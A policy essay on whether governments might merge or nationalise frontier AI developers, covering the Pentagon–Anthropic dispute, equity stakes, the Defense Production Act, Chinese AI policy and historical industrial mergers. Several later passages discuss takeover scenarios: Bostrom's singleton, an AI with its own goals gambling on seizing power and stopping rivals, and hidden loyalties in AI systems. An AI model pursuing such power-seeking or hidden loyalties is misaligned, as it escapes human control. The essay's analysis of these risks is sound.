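The government has used its buying power to reduce the number of its suppliers before. In 1993 the Pentagon told its contractors that it would buy less and expected them to merge, and its main aerospace and defence suppliers fell from 51 to 5 over the decade. AI developers depend far less on the government. Anthropic's whole $200 million contract equalled about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its quarterly revenue still rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion during the dispute. The Pentagon also has a reason to keep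 several developers in business, because it was able to drop Anthropic partly by having others to buy from.

The export order was a stronger measure because it affected all of Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs a licence, so the department didn't have to issue a general rule. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Such orders tend to delay leading developers more than followers, as developers' own safety controls do.

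### Licences and shares

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up classified tests by the National Security Agency and a period for the government to review models before release (Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulation would have to come from Congress. The export letter soon showed, however, that the administration could impose something close to a licence on one company without Congress.

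A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would require AI developers to let the Department of Energy test their models. It would also require the department to draw up options, including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence seemed likely. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft. According to Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), it would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing a billion dollars of damage. Compulsory tests would leave the leading developers separate. They would add to every developer's fixed costs, but the increase would be trivial for a company that spends billions on compute.

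The government has a recent precedent for taking shares in a company. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in unpaid chip grants into a 10% stake in Intel, with no seat on the board. This needed no new law or money, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*. The AI developers have no comparable grants to convert, so OpenAI's Altman proposed that each leading developer donate a 5% stake to a public fund (NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026)). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

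Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) cites another outlet's report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic was not in talks about a government stake. Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the same three companies, payable in shares, Fortune (2026) reports. The public fund would also get votes and half the seats on each company's board, according to Schneier's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*.

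The Sanders bill would leave three companies but give them a common owner, which could weaken competition between them. Suppose Anthropic is about to sign a $10 billion contract, and OpenAI wins it by offering to do the same work for $8 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would gain, but the fund would own half of both companies, so its share of the revenue would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion. With half the seats on each board, the fund could block such price cuts. Voters might object, since they are customers as well as owners.

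If OpenAI gives the government a 5% stake and Anthropic gives it none, officials have a financial reason to favour OpenAI when they award contracts or review new models. A small stake in only one company would therefore do more to produce a single leader than equal stakes in every developer.

### What can the Defense Production Act do?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to put government orders ahead of others. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report large training runs, in an order that Trump has since revoked.

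Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that how far the act could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what the Pentagon demanded, and that the wording can be read either way. A demand for the Claude that Anthropic already sells would look much like an ordinary priority order. A demand that Anthropic train a new version without its safety limits would go much further. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the act against Anthropic would destroy the act's bipartisan support (*Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

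The power to allocate scarce resources may matter more than the power to demand a particular model. If the president could order cloud companies to give most of their AI chips to one developer, that developer would gain a large advantage without a merger, because the others would struggle to train frontier models. Nobody has tried this, and the companies that lost their chips would sue.

Another part of the act lets companies cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The same provision could give rival developers some legal protection to pool research or chips while remaining separate companies.

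### A joint project

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a national AI project so far. Its founding order compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed agreements to take part as suppliers, but they remain separate companies. The mission doesn't train their frontier models or limit what they can sell.

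In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control it. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government wouldn't need to formally nationalise the companies, since developers and cloud companies could form a joint venture under defence contracts. The forecast date hasn't passed. Officials have become much more involved since he wrote, but so far they have dealt with each company separately.

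In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It called for long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act. A programme that pays several leading companies could easily leave all of them in business. The Manhattan Project is also not a precedent for combining companies, because there was no private bomb industry at the time.

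### A state can own rivals

A government can own competing organizations without merging them. The American government has owned two competing nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, when it opened Livermore partly as a rival to Los Alamos. In 2009 it took a stake of about 61% in General Motors and a smaller one in Chrysler, and the two companies kept competing for customers.

A merger doesn't require state ownership either. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket-launch businesses in 2006 with the Pentagon's support. The joint venture was the Pentagon's only supplier of large satellite launches for most of the following decade, until SpaceX qualified to compete. A similar venture between OpenAI and Anthropic would need much less public money than buying either company, and shareholders wouldn't have to sell their shares.

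### Would one Western project be a good idea?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a government that either merges the Western projects, nearly all of them American, or closes all but the leading one. They examine how this would affect racing, the security of the models and the concentration of power.

With one project, Western companies would no longer have to rush to beat one another. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be modest. Teams inside the project might still race, and regulation could also slow down separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

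The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a longer lead can slow down without falling behind when the technology becomes dangerous, and pooling chips should lengthen the American lead. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers were together using about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. By the earlier estimate, each doubling of training compute moves a developer ahead by a little over four months, so the combined project would be about eight months ahead of where OpenAI would be alone. This would be a one-time gain, and a badly managed merger could easily waste eight months.

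Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons why the lead might not grow. A central project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might combine its own developers, perhaps more quickly, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. A government that created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

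A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. By this measure, a single project would be safer even if its greater value to spies tripled its risk to 30%. However, thieves might not get the best model from the weakest of five developers, as they would from a single project. The government could also help the five companies defend themselves without combining them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would try harder.

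Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly that a single project would concentrate power. It wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with rivals, so everyone else could be left with much weaker AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if somebody had built an AI with a secret loyalty to its makers or to a politician. The project would also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could, and they fear that this would make a coup easier. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could also drop that requirement later. Rival companies, by contrast, sell good models because they would otherwise lose customers.

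They tentatively conclude that one project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power. They are much more confident that nobody should be sure either way, and they think how well a project is run matters more than how many there are. Their conclusion also depends on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend), which they put below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power to have fewer projects that could go wrong.

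The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens the argument about power. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms because it had other customers and could go to court. The head of a government project who refused similar terms would probably lose their job.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject the view that a single project is inevitable. They argue that even if automated research gave one developer a large lead, the government could require that developer to sell its rivals a model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute kept growing sevenfold a year, as it has recently, those rivals would be at most about 14 months behind. If it grew a hundredfold a year, they would be at most six months behind, though even that might be too long when progress is so fast.

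### Who wants the state to take over?

Some supporters of nationalisation want to wait until the developers fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that models lose their value within months and that cheap open-weight rivals may make the developers permanently unprofitable. If investors gave up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders would have public laboratories take over the research and local or regional utilities run the data centres. They also want to end wasteful duplicate training runs, which would probably mean combining much of the companies' work.

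Anthropic looks unlikely to fail for now, given its record share sale in November. OpenAI is the more plausible candidate, but if the government took over OpenAI alone, it would create a public developer that competes with private ones. That developer might struggle to keep its staff. Schneier and Sanders want to cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let unhappy researchers leave, but those researchers are a large part of what the government would be buying. Many would go to Google or Anthropic, and Google could become the new leader.

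In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the companies without waiting for a failure. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people shouldn't control. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to do this and pay the owners nothing. Both parts of this plan conflict with American law. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

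That compensation would be enormous. OpenAI's valuation in March and Anthropic's in May add up to about $1.8 trillion, roughly nine times the $200 billion in research and development that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Anthropic is worth considerably more now. A government could afford both companies only by borrowing heavily or waiting for a crash to lower their price.

Adam Thierer opposes both full state ownership and "soft" versions such as government shareholdings. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that officials who own AI companies will end up choosing which firms and technologies to support. He would use broad taxes and general regulation instead. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also warned against nationalisation and called the Sanders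 plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Thierer makes a good objection to merging developers that have kept overtaking each other, but it is weaker against a small non-voting stake in every company, because officials wouldn't have to choose between them.

### What would trigger a merger, and what would get in the way?

The government would probably combine the country's AI companies only after a serious shock. It might want to pool American chips if China took the lead in AI or a war over Taiwan cut off supplies. It might also take control if spies stole a frontier model, or if a developer admitted that it could no longer contain its own model. If OpenAI ran out of money, officials might prefer that an American rival buy it rather than let its chips and staff scatter. Congress did something similar in the 1970s,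 when it combined several bankrupt railways into one company, Conrail.

Even after a shock, the companies would be hard to combine. Google DeepMind's chips, data centres and products are part of Alphabet, and the government couldn't easily separate them from the rest of the company. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies that would also have a say in any merger. Many of the best researchers are foreign and might not get the security clearances that a secret project would require. The developers would also have to choose one training system and one set of research plans, and abandon work that had cost billions.

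For these reasons, the government is more likely to pay several companies to work on a joint programme than to merge them. It can already get much of what it wants by threatening to withhold contracts or permission to sell, without having to manage thousands of researchers.

A merger would also take time, which could be scarce if automated research were speeding up. Nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's decision to blacklist Anthropic and the appeals court's ruling, and the case still isn't over, even though it is only about whether one department may refuse to buy from one company.

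## Would China or other states merge their developers, and how have such mergers fared?

China merged its two big train makers in 2015, five months after announcing the plan. It could move quickly because the state already controlled both. It has done nothing similar with its AI developers, which are mostly private and compete fiercely.

### State money behind rival companies

By June 2026 China had more than 6,600 AI companies, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), but only a handful train models near the frontier. Some earlier contenders have stopped trying. Huxiu's *AI六小虎的分水岭* (2026) follows six start-ups that investors once called the "six little tigers". Baichuan has moved most of its resources to medicine, and 01.AI now concentrates on agents for businesses. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but in 2025 Z.ai spent 4.4 times its revenue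 on research and MiniMax spent 3.2 times.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe the same narrowing at a Shanghai trade fair, where the number of models on show had fallen sharply from more than 100 a year before. But new companies are still arriving. Osawa reports in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building their own models. Like Google, they can pay for this from their other businesses.

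The state supports several of these rivals at once. Its 60-billion-yuan national AI fund (about $9 billion) has disclosed three direct investments, each in a different company. Local governments invest too, as TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) reports. The central government also decides who may import American chips. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) gives the first known allocations of the H200, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory.

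| Company | State support reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 980 million yuan from the national fund, roughly 0.3% of the company's value |
| Moonshot | A share of a funding round that valued it at $35 billion |
| Kuaishou's video model, Kling | 1.4 billion yuan from the national fund, for 1.14% |
| ByteDance and Tencent | 10,000 imported H200 chips each |
| 01.AI | Hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou |

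DeepSeek looks most like a national champion, a company that a government favours or creates to compete for the nation. It began as a hedge fund's side project and at first refused all outside money. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that it turned to state-backed investors mainly because they could get it computing power. Lin expected the national fund to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but the fund directly contributed only about 2% of it. Investors also had to put their money into a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that a later round raised nearly $16 billion from technology companies and powerful state institutions.

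The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), in *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, calls it naive to see the state's stake in DeepSeek as simply support for a national champion. Zhang thinks Beijing wants to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese supply chain, including makers of alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The fund's other investments support this reading, since a government that wanted DeepSeek to absorb its rivals would have little reason to finance Moonshot.

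### Why might Beijing prefer rivals?

China has tried to choose its AI leaders before. In 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" and gave each member a field: Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. By 2019 the team had 15 members. Of today's six leading developers, only Alibaba was on it. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet. If the ministry had merged the team into one company in 2019, it would have backed mostly firms that did not become leading developers, and might have left little room for the other five to grow.

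Rivalry among Chinese developers also gives Beijing much of what it wants from AI. Chan testified to a committee of the US Congress in 2026 that Chinese policymakers care less about a single race to AGI than about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Price wars help with adoption. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, which a monopolist would have had no reason to do, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days.

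Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the system "managed pluralism", in which the state provides power, data centres and protected demand for Chinese chips, and companies compete with one another using them. More than thirty provincial governments also support their own favoured companies, Lin writes, and Anhui's AI plan openly gives regional competition as its reason. A national merger would leave most of these governments without a local company to take credit for.

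Many companies would resist too. Graylin and colleagues found that firms planning to sell abroad often avoid state shareholders because foreign customers distrust them. Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign sales, since few people in China pay for text models. They would lose some of those sales if they were merged into a state company.

Beijing may also find several medium-sized companies easier to control than one big one. It cancelled the $37 billion share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group after Ma criticised regulators, but China had other payment companies it could use. Punishing its only frontier AI developer would harm China more.

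### What could change its mind?

A shortage of chips is the best reason for China to merge its developers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all Chinese companies together owned a little over 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of what OpenAI was using. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Imports won't close the gap soon. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that China may approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that companies must state how many they want and why. Even if one developer got all of them, they would equal only about a ninth of OpenAI's compute.

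If the largest of the six main developers had a third of their combined compute (an invented figure), a merger would triple the compute it could use. By the earlier estimate, that is equivalent to about seven months of progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is only about three months, so in theory a merged Chinese developer could take the lead.

In practice, a merger would yield less, because the developers' chips are of different makes, sit in different places and are partly busy serving customers. A follower that catches up with the leaders also can no longer advance by copying them. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they reach through partners abroad. Washington would find it easier to cut off one state project from these chips than half a dozen private companies.

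Beijing can also pool chips without merging companies. The current five-year plan continues work on a national network that combines computing resources and sends jobs to wherever there is spare capacity, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan. Such a network suits small jobs better than a frontier training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips connected by very fast links. For large runs, import permits are a stronger tool. In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many units of another Nvidia chip they planned to buy, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). If officials began giving nearly all imports to one developer, that would be an early sign of a national project.

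Beijing also dislikes the price wars. In 2025 it began a campaign against "involution", a Chinese term for competition so fierce that everyone loses, and asked industries including AI to compete on quality. Similar concerns about price competition had led it to merge the train makers.

So far, China has come closest to directing a merger in the case of Manus, a maker of AI agents. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, Chinese regulators ordered the deal undone the following April, and Tencent was reportedly buying the company by the summer. Manus builds on other companies' models, so its sale to Tencent wouldn't reduce the number of frontier developers, but the case shows that Beijing will block some buyers from owning a successful AI company.

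### Trains: two Chinese companies become CRRC

The Chinese government split its train maker into two companies, CNR and CSR, in 2000 so that they would compete. They later began undercutting each other abroad. In 2013 CSR won an order in Argentina, reportedly at little more than half the price CNR had quoted. The undercutting ended when the two companies merged to form CRRC.

CRRC became the world's largest train maker, but it has grown slowly. CNR and CSR together had revenue of about 224 billion yuan in 2014, and CRRC had about 246 billion in 2024. Nearly nine tenths of its sales are still in China. Its size also alarmed some abroad. The US Congress voted in 2019 to bar spending federal transit money on its trains, and Siemens and Alstom cited CRRC when they tried to merge their own train businesses, a merger the European Commission blocked.

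There is little sign that the merger slowed innovation. China's Fuxing high-speed trains entered service in 2017, though CNR and CSR had built the prototypes as separate companies. The national railway can no longer make two suppliers compete for its orders, but it is such a large customer that CRRC can hardly ignore its wishes on price.

### Computers: Britain's answer to IBM

In 1968 the British government encouraged ICT and English Electric's computer business to merge into International Computers Limited, or ICL. The government wanted a company large enough to compete with IBM, so it provided £13.5 million for research and took a stake of about 10%. ICL was the largest computer maker outside the United States.

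ICL inherited two product lines that couldn't run each other's software, and took until 1974 to launch a common replacement. By then IBM had moved on to newer machines. ICL got into serious trouble in 1981, when the government guaranteed £200 million of its loans and the company turned to Fujitsu of Japan for chip technology. Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990.

The merger was not a complete failure, since ICL outlasted General Electric and RCA by many years, though both were much richer and had left the mainframe business by 1971. But ICL never became a serious threat to IBM, and the merger left the British government with only one British supplier of large computers.

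### Weapons: the Pentagon's "Last Supper"

Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry gave the Pentagon's 1993 warning to contractors at a dinner the industry calls the Last Supper. The Pentagon then agreed to pay part of the cost of combining companies and closing plants if it expected to save more than it spent. The 51 main contractors became five, but some would have merged or closed anyway, because spending on new weapons had fallen by more than half since the mid-1980s.

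By 1998 the government had begun to worry that the mergers had gone too far, and it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of tactical missile suppliers had fallen from 13 to three. When the Pentagon ordered a new nuclear missile in 2020, only Northrop bid, and by 2024 the expected cost had risen by 81%. The programme had other problems, but the Pentagon couldn't threaten to switch to another supplier.

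The evidence on costs is more favorable to the mergers than this example. The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found in 2020 that the mergers led to more contracts with a single bidder but did not significantly raise the cost of large weapon systems. They think the government's power as the main buyer kept prices down. Some of the innovation came from companies outside the five, such as SpaceX, which broke a state-approved launch monopoly.

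### Airbus: a merger that added a competitor

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German aircraft makers. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. The partners' separate airliners had sold poorly, but together they eventually overtook Boeing with the help of launch aid.

Combining weak European companies into Airbus produced a stronger, innovative competitor. Its A320 of 1987 was the first airliner whose pilots steered entirely through digital computers. Airlines could still buy from Boeing, so the combination gave them more choice and avoided the main drawback of the other three mergers.

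The Airbus partners needed decades to become one company, and kept separate factories and owners until 2001. Even in 2006, French and German engineers on the A380 were using different versions of their design software, so the wiring didn't fit and the aircraft was about two years late.

### Champions in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Other governments are supporting AI companies that are far from the frontier, so merging them would be an attempt to catch up with the leaders, as Airbus was, rather than a combination of leaders, as a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be. France's public investment bank owns shares in Mistral, the best-known European developer, but no European company combines developers from several countries.

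In August 2025, South Korea picked five teams to compete to build national models, with regular tests to reduce them to about two. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Japan seems more inclined to back a single developer. Press reports in December 2025 described a plan for SoftBank, Preferred Networks and other companies to form a joint developer, with about 1 trillion yen of public support over five years.

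Saudi Arabia has gone furthest toward merging its AI developers. Its sovereign wealth fund created Humain in 2025 to bring together the kingdom's AI models and data centres, and the state oil company, Aramco, agreed in outline to add its own AI assets. The United Arab Emirates still has at least two state-backed groups that build models.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

| | Settled technology | One dominant buyer | Duplicated plant |
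|---|---|---|---|
| CRRC | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| ICL | No | No | Some, plus two incompatible product lines |
| US defence | In part | Yes | Yes, after budget cuts |
| Airbus | Mostly | No | Several national makers, each too small |
| Frontier AI | No | No | Duplicated research, but full data centres |

Airbus shows that a merger can create a strong competitor without a dominant buyer. A dominant buyer matters more when a merger leaves no alternative supplier, because the buyer can resist high prices. Most AI users are companies and individuals without that power. A merged developer that worked only for the military would be closer to the defence case, and a state could create one without intervening in the commercial market.

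Mergers work better when the technology is settled, because merging forces a choice between designs. CNR and CSR made similar trains, so combining them sacrificed little. ICL had to choose between product lines while computers were changing quickly, and AI is changing faster. A state that combined its developers in September 2025 might well have built the new company around OpenAI's methods and dropped those of Anthropic, which took the lead nine months later.

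A merger saves money on duplicate facilities only if some of them can be closed. The Pentagon's suppliers had underused factories, but AI developers in both countries are short of chips, so a merged developer would keep every data centre running. It would save mainly on research, by training one frontier model instead of several. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, that saving would be large, but it would also remove the independent attempts that have repeatedly produced a new leader. China has so few chips to divide that giving up some of those attempts might still be worthwhile.

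## Could one leader pull away from the rest of the world?

A country that merged its AI developers, or whose best company beat all the others, would still face other states with their own armies, factories and chips. To become the single dominant power, it would have to turn better AI into power that none of them could resist. It might do this by force, or by growing its economy until theirs hardly mattered.

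### The arguments of Bostrom and MacAskill

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a lead of months could be enough for one project to pull away if the last stage of AI development is very fast. If a project went from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) in a few weeks, a rival three months behind would not have begun that stage when the leader finished. The leader's AI could then stop the rival from going further. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top. If the last stage takes years, several projects will probably go through it together.

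The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy rather than using the bombs to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, that plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. Bostrom thinks an AI might not show the same restraint, because few people would bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, but an AI with different goals might. His argument applies to an AI acting on its own, rather than to a president with an obedient AI, who would still have a lot to lose.

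The atomic bomb may not have given the United States a decisive advantage. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection there. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and a government would probably confiscate its assets before it got that far. Today's developers start out much larger than that team, but even Anthropic, at $81 billion a year, would have to grow more than a thousandfold to match the world economy.

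In a note on world government for Forethought, William MacAskill starts with who controls the AI. The builders of AGI have to decide who has the final say when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, that board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their AI projects. It could also choose to hand power back. MacAskill calls this list speculative, and other governments would have strong reasons to step in first.

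### How could a country win without attacking anyone?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes a peaceful route in which the country leading in AI grows faster than the others until it produces nearly everything.

Suppose a country has 25% of world output, about the American share today. Its economy grows 30% a year and the rest of the world grows 3%. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or 1.26, each year. It therefore reaches half of world output after

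ln 3 ÷ ln 1.26 ≈ 4.7 years.

| Growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader has half of world output | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.7 | 14 |
| 15% a year | 9 | 27 |
| 3% for three years, then 30% | Never; it stays at 40% | Never |

In the last row, other countries need three years to copy whatever made the leader grow so fast. The leader gets past half only if copying takes longer than 4.7 years, as it did for jet aircraft but not for AI models.

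Davidson's own argument has growth speeding up as an economy gets bigger, because AI lets a country turn output into more workers, who produce more output. The equation is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k is a constant. Take two blocs that don't trade or copy each other, one with 60% of world output and one with 40%, and choose k so that the larger starts out growing at 30% a year. The smaller then starts at 20%. The larger bloc has 69% of world output after two years and 86% after three.

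A country with 25% of world output would lose this contest if the countries producing the other 75% traded with one another, so a leader would first need more than half. Davidson thinks that is possible. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's rose by a similar factor, the US share would be about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

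Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries would copy the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A superintelligent system might tell German workers how to build better robots in their own factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks this would happen only through a very large and well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a bloc of allies against authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

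A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that less would leak than it suggests, because once AI systems do all the research, no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is a good argument about research ideas, but it doesn't apply to robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. But other countries could anticipate this, and it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

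### Is the American lead over China growing?

The United States is pulling away from the rest of the world in computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) uses the same data and reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips, but many of them are weak. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

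China can't soon make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

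Smuggled chips have therefore been important to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. It also notes that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by their first destination, so the gap is good evidence that servers reach China through other countries, but weaker evidence of how many contain AI chips.

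The United States has loosened its limits on chip exports and then tightened them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the administration had approved for sale there. McGuire argues against this change in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. On 19 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that a White House adviser has since said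 the government will tighten them further if it confirms that the most advanced chips have reached China.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much the choice of policy matters. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

| American policy | American compute as a multiple of Chinese, 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip making slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
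|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling, renting and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group expects something in between, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Anthropic has argued that democracies should protect their lead in compute. It may well be right about the effects of compute, but it also competes with the Chinese companies that would lose access.

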